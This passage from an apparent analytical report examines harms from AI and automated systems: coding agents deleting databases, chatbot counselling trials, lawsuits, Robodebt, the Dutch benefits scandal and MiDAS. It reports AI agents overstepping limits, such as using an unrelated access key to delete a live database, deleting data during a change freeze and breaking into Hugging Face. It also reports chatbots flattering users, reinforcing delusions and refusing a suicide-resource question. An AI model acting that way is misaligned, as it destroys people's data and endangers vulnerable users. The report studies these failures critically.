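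The way a database collects stories also affects its size. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news coverage. It listed 9,218 incidents when the AI Incident Database, which relies on human editors, had 1,460. This is partly because the monitor may count articles published more than four days apart as separate incidents.

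### Deleted data and failed websites

Some of the recent failures that appear most damaging happened in work with almost no social content. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix this by using an access key from an unrelated file to delete some stored data, which included the live database. The cloud provider's system did not ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. Rental firms lost bookings, and some couldn't find records for people who had come to collect a car.

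The provider says it has since restored the data, which would make the loss much smaller than it first appeared. But the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss" as well as a 30-hour outage. It also lists the industry as real estate, perhaps because its AI-generated summary calls PocketOS a "rental management platform". Any comparison of industries or losses based on these labels would include both problems.

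Fortune (2025) reported a similar case from July 2025, in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

At larger companies, it is often unclear how much of the blame belongs to AI. Amazon's cloud service had a 13-hour outage in December 2025, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Engineers had let the company's AI coding tool make changes, but Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions and called the outage a "user error" (Fortune, 2026). In March 2026, a six-hour failure of Amazon's shopping site stopped millions of customers from checking out. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes a series of outages that month and reports that, according to Amazon, only one directly involved AI tools. In that case, Amazon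 said, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

AI can also contribute to a failure without making a mistake. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) reports on outages at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked them to botched repairs of security flaws that AI had found. The AI may have been right about every flaw, and people may have broken the systems by rushing to fix them. ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) reports that some people suspected a new AI system at the Federal Aviation Administration of causing a halt to US flights that month, but officials denied any connection.

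In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR, an independent evaluator.

These cases suggest that technical errors can do serious harm even when someone catches them. People usually notice an outage within minutes, but that helps only if they can still undo the damage. In the PocketOS case, the loss depended mainly on whether a usable backup existed, and it would have been smaller if the agent had needed permission to delete anything. Irreversibility and missing checks explain this failure well.

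But the technical cases have no totals either. Developers give coding agents enormous numbers of tasks, so a few striking failures could occur even if the rate of harm is very low. These failures also passed through the same filters as the social cases. The public knows about PocketOS and the Replit deletion largely because the people affected described them on social media.

### Risks that a language model imagined

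Databases also can't include harms that haven't happened yet. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (August 2026), La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues tried to anticipate them by having a language model, GPT-4o mini, describe what could go wrong if AI agents did or assisted with various jobs. They gave it 2,078 computer-based O\*NET tasks and had it list up to five risks for each and label their severity, which produced 8,356 scenarios. The table shows some of the categories.

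| Kind of risk | Share of scenarios | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions, such as misreading data or giving wrong advice | 30.6% | 88% |
| Loss of workers' skills and oversight | 21.3% | 21% |
| Operational failures | 8.9% | 60% |
| Discriminatory outcomes | 4.2% | 89% |
| Psychological and social risks | 4.1% | 25% |
| Manipulative behaviour | 0.1% | 50% |

These shares mostly show what the model tends to write about. Manipulation and psychological harm make up very little of the total, which would count against the common view if the shares were forecasts. But the model produced an average of four scenarios per task because the researchers had asked for up to five, so a harmless task could easily get as many as a dangerous one. The same model also rated the severity of the scenarios. La Malfa and colleagues warn against treating the frequencies as estimates of how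 often the risks occur.

To check the scenarios, the researchers asked 45 workers to rate 450 scenarios from their own occupations, and the average plausibility score was 4.03 out of 5. But a plausible event can still be extremely rare. Most workers would find it plausible that an AI agent could send a confidential file to the wrong client, whether it happens once in a hundred emails or once in ten million.

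None of the 8,356 imagined scenarios involved geopolitical and security risks, a kind of harm that has already occurred. La Malfa and colleagues had to add a category for these risks when they compared the scenarios with 222 real workplace incidents and 11 failures from a test of AI agents. Restricting the tasks to computer work also left out much of what makes a job interpersonal, such as calming a frightened patient in person.

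Imagined risks are more useful as a list of things to test. In 17% of the scenarios, workers stop questioning or checking what the AI produces. Incident databases probably wouldn't record this by itself, because there is no single event to report. If it happens, every later error is less likely to be caught, in both social and technical tasks.

### Where the totals could come from

Companies that use AI already have much of the missing information. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends working with them to get internal audit data and logs of near misses (failures caught before they did harm). Aviation has a mature system for reporting near misses confidentially, but the paper finds that health care AI and content moderation have nothing as standardised.

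In practice, a log contains only the errors that someone eventually recognised, so a researcher can't calculate the error rate or the detection rate from it alone. Later crashes and security audits would reveal many of the errors missing from a coding agent's log, but a company whose chatbot gives marriage advice would have to ask users months later how things had turned out.

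## Deployments in care and counselling

Unlike incident databases, clinical trials follow everyone who used a system, including the people it helped. In most trials of AI counselling, users' symptoms improved, and few trials reported harm. The worst reported harm has occurred when a person in crisis talked to a chatbot for weeks or months and nobody else saw the conversation.

People use the term "AI therapy" for three different arrangements:

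| Arrangement | Example | Who can use it | Who else sees the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised clinical tool | Therabot | People whom staff have screened | Clinicians |
| Unsupervised wellness product | Noni | Anyone who signs up | Usually nobody |
| General chatbot used as a counsellor | ChatGPT | Almost anyone | Usually nobody |

People use ChatGPT for counselling on their own initiative, so no one decides beforehand whom it suits or who should check on them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health.

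### Therabot and its staff

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a chatbot trained on expert-written dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of it on 210 adults with depression, an anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned participants to Therabot or a waiting list. Therabot users received daily prompts for four weeks and could keep using it for another four.

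Symptoms fell significantly more among Therabot users than among people on the waiting list, for all three conditions and at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average reductions of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating-disorder concerns. These figures seem to compare users with their own earlier scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. Comparing users with a waiting list also can't show whether Therabot works better than a human therapist or a self-help book.

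The trial had far more safeguards than an ordinary app. The researchers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and used a second AI model to look for signs of a crisis. Clinicians read every message Therabot sent. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

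If half the participants had access to Therabot, about 100 people sent it about 26,000 messages in the first four weeks. Thirteen corrections would then be only about one for every 2,000 messages, but about one for every eight users. At the same rate, a million users would receive about 130,000 inappropriate replies, with no staff to correct them. The number could be higher among the public, which includes people whom the trial excluded.

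### Comparisons with other treatments

Other randomised trials have compared AI counselling with more than a waiting list. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) tested a platform called Kai against group therapy in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance*. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy app called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports a trial of Wysa, a mental health app, among patients waiting for therapy from Britain's National Health Service.

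| Product | Participants | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai, 12 weeks | 995 distressed students in Israel | Group therapy and a waiting list | Anxiety fell about 2 points more than in either other group, on a 21-point scale |
| ChatMind, 3 weeks | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | ChatGPT and no treatment | Depression fell more than with no treatment on one of two scales, but no more than with ChatGPT |
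| Wysa, 12 weeks | 76 patients waiting for therapy | A control group | Depression changed by about the same amount in both groups |

The Kai result is the most impressive because the AI did better than human therapists, but those therapists were running group therapy, which reduced anxiety no more than being on a waiting list did. Kai users' anxiety fell 2.17 points more than in group therapy and 2.15 points more than on the waiting list. The trial didn't compare Kai with individual therapy. According to Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips*, the platform also alerts a human support team, on call day and night, when it detects acute distress. The university ran the study in collaboration with Kai's developer.

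In the ChatMind trial, a product designed for therapy did no better than ChatGPT, a general chatbot. People were also more likely to finish their sessions with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%). *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study of 45 students, suggests the opposite about engagement. Students kept to their weekly practice 71% of the time with a structured tool for learning emotional skills and 42% of the time with a general chatbot. Both studies are too small to settle whether a specialised design helps.

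The Wysa trial tested AI on patients whom doctors had referred for treatment, but only 99 of the 625 invited patients agreed to take part. The researchers lost contact with 30 of the 76 they randomised, so the trial can't rule out a useful benefit. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, report a larger pilot from the company Slingshot AI, which followed 299 users with at least moderate symptoms. They found large average improvements but classed 57% of the users as non-responding. The pilot had no control group, and people often seek help when they feel worst, so some users would probably have improved anyway.

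Trials of this size can measure average benefits but not rare disasters. Kuta and colleagues reported no adverse events among the 104 people who used either chatbot. If a share *u* of users come to serious harm, the chance of seeing no such case among *n* users is

$$(1-u)^n$$

With 104 users, that chance stays above 5% until *u* reaches about 2.8%. The trial is therefore compatible with harm to more than 1 in 50 users, which would mean at least tens of thousands of people on a product with millions of users. The trial also probably included no one in acute danger, since OpenAI's weekly figures suggest that such users are rare.

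### Unsafe replies in simulated therapy

Researchers can test how AI responds to people in danger without risking anyone's safety by writing the client's messages themselves. For *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten clinical guides and ran two experiments based on them.

Moore and colleagues tested language models for stigma. They described fictional people with depression, alcohol dependence, schizophrenia or only everyday worries, then asked the models whether they would, for example, work closely with the person or live next door. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75% of the time. None of the models gave stigmatising answers about the people with everyday worries. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not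 predict how a chatbot would treat a client.

The other experiment comes closer to measuring errors. A psychiatrist on the team wrote two messages for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, delusions, mania, and obsessive or compulsive behaviour. In one message, a client claims to be dead and wonders why everyone is acting normally. A good reply would tell the client that they are alive, but none of the language models did. In another message, a client mentions a painful loss and then asks for information that a suicidal person could misuse. GPT-4o expressed sympathy and suggested professional help, but it also supplied the information.

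Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately to 93% of the messages, while every model scored below 80%, so the models were wrong at least about three times as often. Commercial therapy bots responded appropriately about half the time, although each gave just ten answers. Of these bots, Noni, the only one from a platform dedicated to therapy, did worst, at about 40%.

Every message in the test was a warning sign that called for a particular response, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary counselling. A counsellor could fail the test and still handle most sessions well. It is still the clearest evidence that AI has done worse than professionals on an interpersonal task. The models handled mania well almost every time, but GPT-4o handled delusions well only about 45% of the time. Clients with either symptom are vulnerable, and both conversations are interpersonal, so something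 more specific must explain the difference. Moore and colleagues suspect that sycophancy contributes to the poor responses to delusions.

### Newer models and longer conversations

Those models are now old, and the closest thing to a retest uses different material. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 excerpts from real chatbot conversations in which 18 people had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Newer models wrote a reply at each point where the original chatbot had replied, and another model judged the new replies.

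In the original conversations, 86% of the chatbots' replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, compared with 16% of GPT-5.4's replies. About half of this drop comes from how the researchers chose the excerpts. They picked conversations that had gone badly, so another attempt was likely to look better even if the models had not improved. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was 50%, so GPT-5.4's 16% is still a large improvement.

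Progress has been uneven over time and across companies. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63% of the excerpts that called for it, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B did so in 5%. One version of Grok facilitated harm in nearly 12% of the relevant replies, compared with under 1% for GPT-5.4. The automatic judge was right about 78% of the time, so small differences mean little. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since been superseded.

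*Beyond Simulations* (2026) also found that a newer model can be worse. It compared successive versions of GPT-5 with Ash, an app built for mental health support. The table shows how often each gave a harmful reply to test questions.

| Subject | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 0.4% | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Eating disorders | 8.4% | 18% | 58% | 54% |
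| Substance abuse | 9.9% | 31% | 54% | 45% |

Ash's low rates suggest that developers can prevent many of these errors with purpose-built products. But a low rate of harmful replies is not enough by itself, because a chatbot could achieve it by refusing to talk. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a RAND Corporation study in which ChatGPT wouldn't directly answer a question about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, a refusal that could also do harm.

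Most tests use short conversations, which may make chatbots look safer than they are. In *DelusionEval*, adding 350 earlier messages to the excerpts raised the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm from 30% to 41%. People who report serious harm have usually exchanged far more messages than that. The 19 participants in the chat-log study had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots, an average of about 20,600 each.

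In those logs, more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and about a fifth misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations tended to last much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already talking constantly may have grown attached. When users mentioned violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. Many participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the logs can illustrate how conversations go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

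### Tessa and the eating-disorder helpline

In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) announced that it would close its helpline and promote a chatbot called Tessa. The helpline's staff had voted to unionise before the decision, according to CBS News. Michigan Public (2023) reports that researchers designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, and that its problems came from AI features added later.

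Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot after hearing about the change. It gave her weight-loss tips, including counting calories and eating fewer than she burned. She published an account of her experience and said that such habits had led to her own illness. NEDA took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing the plan and acknowledged that the chatbot might have given harmful information, Fortune (2023) reported.

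Much of Tessa's advice would have been unremarkable on a diet website, but it was dangerous for the people likely to read it. The mistake didn't depend on misreading anyone's feelings. Anyone who knew about eating disorders could have recognised it immediately, but it was only caught when a member of the public reported it. Some users with an eating disorder might have welcomed the advice and never complained.

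### Lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Character.AI runs an app where people talk to AI characters, mostly created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used it heavily, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that his intimate conversations with the chatbots led to his death.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), so the court never decided what caused the death.

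Character.AI has since stopped offering open-ended roleplay to users under 18. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy protection and blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. It is still operating while it looks for a buyer. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) scheduled an auction for 1 December and a sale hearing for 3 and 4 December. State attorneys general have asked the court to protect minors and users' privacy before the company sells its data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*.

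OpenAI faces a larger group of cases. Two legal organisations filed seven suits against it in November 2025, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), these states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to harm themselves or others.

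OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also said nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or similar purposes, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. Those figures may be correct, but they are of little help in judging the allegations. If one teenager in a hundred spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent ten minutes, the average would be about 13 minutes.

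The claims in the October suits are allegations, and even a win for the states might not settle whether ChatGPT caused particular deaths, because a court can decide a consumer protection case on whether a company misled people about the safety of its product. Chat logs can establish what a chatbot wrote, but not what the user would have done without it. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they have told it. If that is true, other people are less likely to notice the chatbot's errors.

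### A failure in deciding who gets care

AI can also do harm in health care without talking to anyone. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that helped US hospitals decide which patients should get extra support with complex illnesses. The software, which was not a language model, scored patients by predicting how much their care would cost.

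Cost was a poor substitute for need, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software predicted costs well, so a hospital that checked its predictions against later bills would have found nothing wrong. Patients couldn't notice the error either, because they aren't told about programmes they weren't offered. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with medical records for thousands of patients. Choosing who should get scarce care is a normative task, as is an insurer's decision about coverage. This failure therefore did involve social content, though a more sympathetic chatbot would not have helped the patients the software passed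 over.

### The user's condition or the conversation

The next table compares how these failures happened. The row for the lawsuits describes what the plaintiffs allege.

| Case | Long conversations | Agreement with the user | Another person watching | User's condition | When the problem became visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot trial | Six hours per user on average | Not reported | Clinicians read every message | Ill, but screened for acute danger | During the trial |
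| Tessa | Not needed | Not needed | Nobody stepped in before the public complaint | At risk of an eating disorder | As soon as Maxwell tried it |
| Delusion chat logs | Thousands of messages | Very common | Usually nobody | Delusional, sometimes suicidal | Often after the harm |
| Lawsuits | Often | Yes | Usually nobody | Often young or in crisis | Often after the harm |
| Hospital software | None | None | Nobody compared scores with health | Seriously ill | After researchers studied the records |

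Users' vulnerability seems to explain harm better than interpersonal content does. Users of Kai and ChatMind had highly personal conversations, and most seem to have come to no harm. But Tessa's advice was dangerous even though it was closer to a leaflet than to counselling. In simulated therapy, some of the chatbot's unsafe replies were also plain facts that would have been harmless to almost anyone else.

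This comparison has a weakness because the safer deployments also had other protections. Kai had staff on call, and ChatMind directed people to national helplines when it detected signs of a crisis. A fairer test, which none of these studies ran, would give the same vulnerable people help with a budget in one period and emotional support in another, with the same chatbot and supervision in both. If harm appeared only with the emotional support, interpersonal content would matter independently of vulnerability.

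Interpersonal content probably increases the danger for people who are already vulnerable. Someone who feels that a chatbot loves them has a reason to keep talking, and *DelusionEval* found that safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer. Users are also unlikely to show anyone an intimate conversation. These effects depend on the product's design as well as the task. A counselling app could end conversations after an hour, or ask the user to name a friend it may contact in an emergency.

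### Laws on AI therapy

Some US states have started to restrict AI therapy. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) cites a law "prohibiting AI therapy" that Illinois announced in August 2025. The law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, lets licensed therapists use AI for paperwork and similar support, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself or communicate with clients as a therapist would. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. A less restrictive Utah law from the same year, H.B. 452, requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies can do with users' data.

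The Illinois law restricts the safest arrangement more than the riskiest one. A commercial service that worked like Therabot would probably be illegal there even if clinicians read every message, because the AI would still be communicating with clients. The law largely doesn't cover general chatbots that don't claim to offer therapy, although many people use them for therapy. The ban may still protect people from products falsely marketed as therapists. But it could push some users from a specialised app to a general chatbot, which would leave them worse off if the results for Ash and GPT-5 are typical.

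### The value of care from a person

Some objections to AI therapy would remain even if it worked perfectly. Moore and colleagues (2025) argue that a therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between therapist and client, requires human characteristics such as having an identity and something at stake. A therapist gives up time for a client and is responsible for the advice, while a chatbot can write "I'm here for you" to a million people at once without giving up anything.

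The trials challenge part of this argument. Therabot's users rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists, and many of Kai's users found it easier to open up to a machine. AI can provide an alliance if an alliance is only something the client feels. Questionnaires measure that feeling, so they cannot show that an alliance exists if it also requires another person who actually cares.

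Suppose *k* is the value that a client loses when no person cares for them, regardless of the outcome. The expected loss from delegation becomes

$$L = p\,[\,d \cdot r + (1-d)\cdot c\,] + v + k$$

Better AI reduces the error rate *p* but leaves *k* unchanged. Social content would therefore matter independently of errors, because *k* is probably large in counselling and close to zero in payroll software. But *k* could also be small for some counselling clients, such as a student who only wants breathing exercises before an exam.

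The size of *k* also depends on what care a person would get without AI. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, says there is "no replacement for in-person care" but far too little of it. He estimates that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. For someone who would otherwise get no help, AI replaces no human care, so *k* is zero. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* therefore favours combining AI, as an easy first step, with group therapy, which offers shared experience and honest feedback from other people.

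That reasoning assumes the supply of human care is fixed, but organisations can change it. Before NEDA promoted Tessa, callers to its helpline could reach a person. The plan to rely on a chatbot would have removed that option even if all of the chatbot's advice had been sound.

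## Deployments in courts and benefit offices

Some of the largest known harms from automated decisions have come from welfare agencies that used software to demand money back from people on benefits. Deciding who owes the state money is a normative task. But most of the errors came from bad arithmetic, unlawful rules or harsh penalties, and they did so much damage because the people accused had to prove they owed nothing.

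### Robodebt and the average fortnight

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated search, known as Robodebt, for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on recipients' earnings in each fortnight, which they had to report, but the tax office held only totals for longer periods. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the system spread each total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

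Suppose someone earned A$1,200 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then lost the job and claimed benefit for the second half. Their earnings for the year were 13 × A$1,200, or A$15,600, which averages A$600 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The person correctly reported earning nothing in the 13 fortnights on benefit, but the system counted A$600 of earnings in each of them.

To turn this into a debt, take a simplified income test with invented figures, in which the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The debt is then

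$$D = n\,t\,(\bar{y} - a) = 13 \times 0.5 \times (600 - 100) = 3{,}250$$

where *n* is the number of fortnights on benefit, *t* is the rate at which earnings reduce it, *ȳ* is the averaged income and *a* is the amount a person can earn before the benefit falls. The person owes nothing but gets a bill for A$3,250.

Deanna Amato's case was very similar. According to Austaxpolicy, she told a later inquiry that she had worked full-time for the first six months of the tax year and then claimed a student benefit. The government said she owed just over A$3,200 and took her tax refund as part payment. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) reports that after she went to court, officials asked her employers for records and cut the debt to A$1.48.

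Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government data for the inquiry and found that few recipients with any income had a stable income over the year. The share ranged from less than 3% of those on youth payments to between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. The errors didn't cancel out, because people tend to claim benefits in the fortnights when they earn least.

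The method was also unlawful. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia declared that a debt was invalid if it rested only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person's income had been steady. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and stated that the law did not need to change.

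The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Every debt that relied only on averaging was legally invalid, though some of these people may still have owed money. Officials had not modelled how often the system would claim too much, so there is no error rate to compare with those from tests of AI. About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the class action were ineligible for compensation, largely because officials had worked out their debts from payslips and bank statements.

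People noticed the error long before the government corrected it. By May 2017, a tribunal that reviews government decisions had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government did not appeal these decisions, but it kept using the method for another two and a half years. Detecting most errors would not have helped claimants much while officials could ignore the tribunal's findings.

Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily (2026) reports that it has instead cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. In June 2026, the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of an earlier A$112 million. The new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt claim had materially contributed to the death.

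### Who had to prove the debt

Australia had matched benefit records with tax records since 1991, and officials used to investigate each discrepancy before claiming any money. They could also require employers to provide information, according to inquiry text reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Under Robodebt, the benefit recipient received a letter and had to explain the discrepancy, often with payslips from years earlier. Anyone who couldn't was issued a debt, sometimes with a 10% penalty. Whiteford reports that cases rose from 20,000 in one year to nearly 800,000 the next.

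The department reduced its own checking cost, *v* in the formula for expected loss, by leaving the checking to claimants. They were worse at it, since some had lost their records and others had moved and never saw the letter. The department also had no financial reason to look for mistakes, because it kept the money from uncorrected errors.

An electricity company could make the same arithmetic mistake by spreading a year's consumption evenly over its customers' bills, but it could not take the money from their tax refunds, and a wrong bill would not suggest that they were cheats. Many people told the court in 2021 that Robodebt had made them feel ashamed, and some described thoughts of suicide. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the official inquiry's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

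The normative setting therefore explains much of the harm the errors did but little of their frequency. If officials had kept contacting employers to investigate the discrepancies the software found, most of the false ones would probably have done no harm.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority kept staff involved when it used a model to assess parents' applications for childcare allowance, and the staff made matters worse. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate, and staff then checked the ones it selected. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was Dutch. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality discriminatory.

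A high score only led to a check. The financial ruin came from officials' later decisions, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry. Under an "all or nothing" rule, a parent who had made a small mistake could lose the allowance for the whole year. For example, a family that received €10,000 and was €200 short on its own contribution to the childcare fees could have to repay all €10,000. If the authority also suspected malice or gross negligence, it refused a personal repayment plan and demanded equal instalments over 24 months, or about €417 a month in this example. Families who couldn't pay risked losing their cars or homes.

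Officials also stopped payments to all the parents at a childcare organisation they suspected of fraud, sometimes before investigating any of the families, and they needed no risk model to do so. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reports that a witness at a later inquiry stressed that the stoppages "were not automated decisions" and that someone had made them on purpose.

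The rules allowed little leniency. In 2004 an official advisory body recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases, but the cabinet rejected it, in effect because the authority had to process benefits mechanically. The courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The authority also received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by awarding fewer benefits incorrectly. That target rewarded officials for finding mistakes but not for treating families fairly, much like the call-length target for the invented phone agents.

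By the end of 2025, the Dutch government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and spent about €6.9 billion on redress, according to the House of Representatives' *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Parents who completed a full assessment received about €40,400 on average.

Even the number of victims is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Many of them had qualified for compensation because the authority had apparently stopped their allowance without warning, but its records listed warning letters. The Dutch Ministry of Finance rejects the claim in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), arguing that the records show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether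 or how the parent replied. The government has refused to reassess everyone, so the true number may never be known.

The scandal is therefore weak evidence about the risk model's error rate. The 2020 inquiry did not examine the model's use of nationality, and nobody has established how many of the victims the model selected. The scandal is stronger evidence about oversight, because staff checked the selected cases but applied a rule under which a minor mistake and a fraud could have the same result.

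### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. According to a federal appeals court's account of the claimants' allegations in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2019), MiDAS could spread a worker's earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter, the same kind of mistake as Robodebt's. If the result differed from what the worker had reported, MiDAS sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the worker no longer used. If the worker did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could automatically make a finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum, so someone accused of taking US$1,000 could owe US$5,000 in repayment and penalties, plus interest.

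The state later reviewed these findings. In *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, Robert Charette (2018) reports that 85% of the 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 made with some staff involvement. These error rates apply only to fraud findings, not to all benefit claims.

The comparison suggests that human involvement helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But even when a member of staff had taken part, nearly half of the accusations were false, so some kinds of oversight achieve little.

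| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or model | Spread income evenly over fortnights | Risk model, then repayment of a whole year's allowance for small mistakes | Treated discrepancies and unanswered questions as fraud |
| People or cases | About 433,000 people | 43,753 recognised victims, a disputed figure | 40,195 fully automated fraud findings |
| Errors found on review | All debts based only on averaging were invalid | No reliable rate | 85% of fully automated findings |
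| Money | A$1.763 billion claimed, A$751 million collected | About €6.9 billion spent on redress by the end of 2025 | About US$21 million refunded, then a US$20 million settlement |
| Time before correction | More than four years | At least six years | Nearly two years |

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, but the people it had accused waited much longer for compensation. Michigan's Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 that they could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to the settlement later that year.

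### Insurance cover and nH Predict

Health insurers also decide what people are entitled to. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The complaint in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* alleges that the company used these estimates to stop paying for older patients' care against their doctors' advice.

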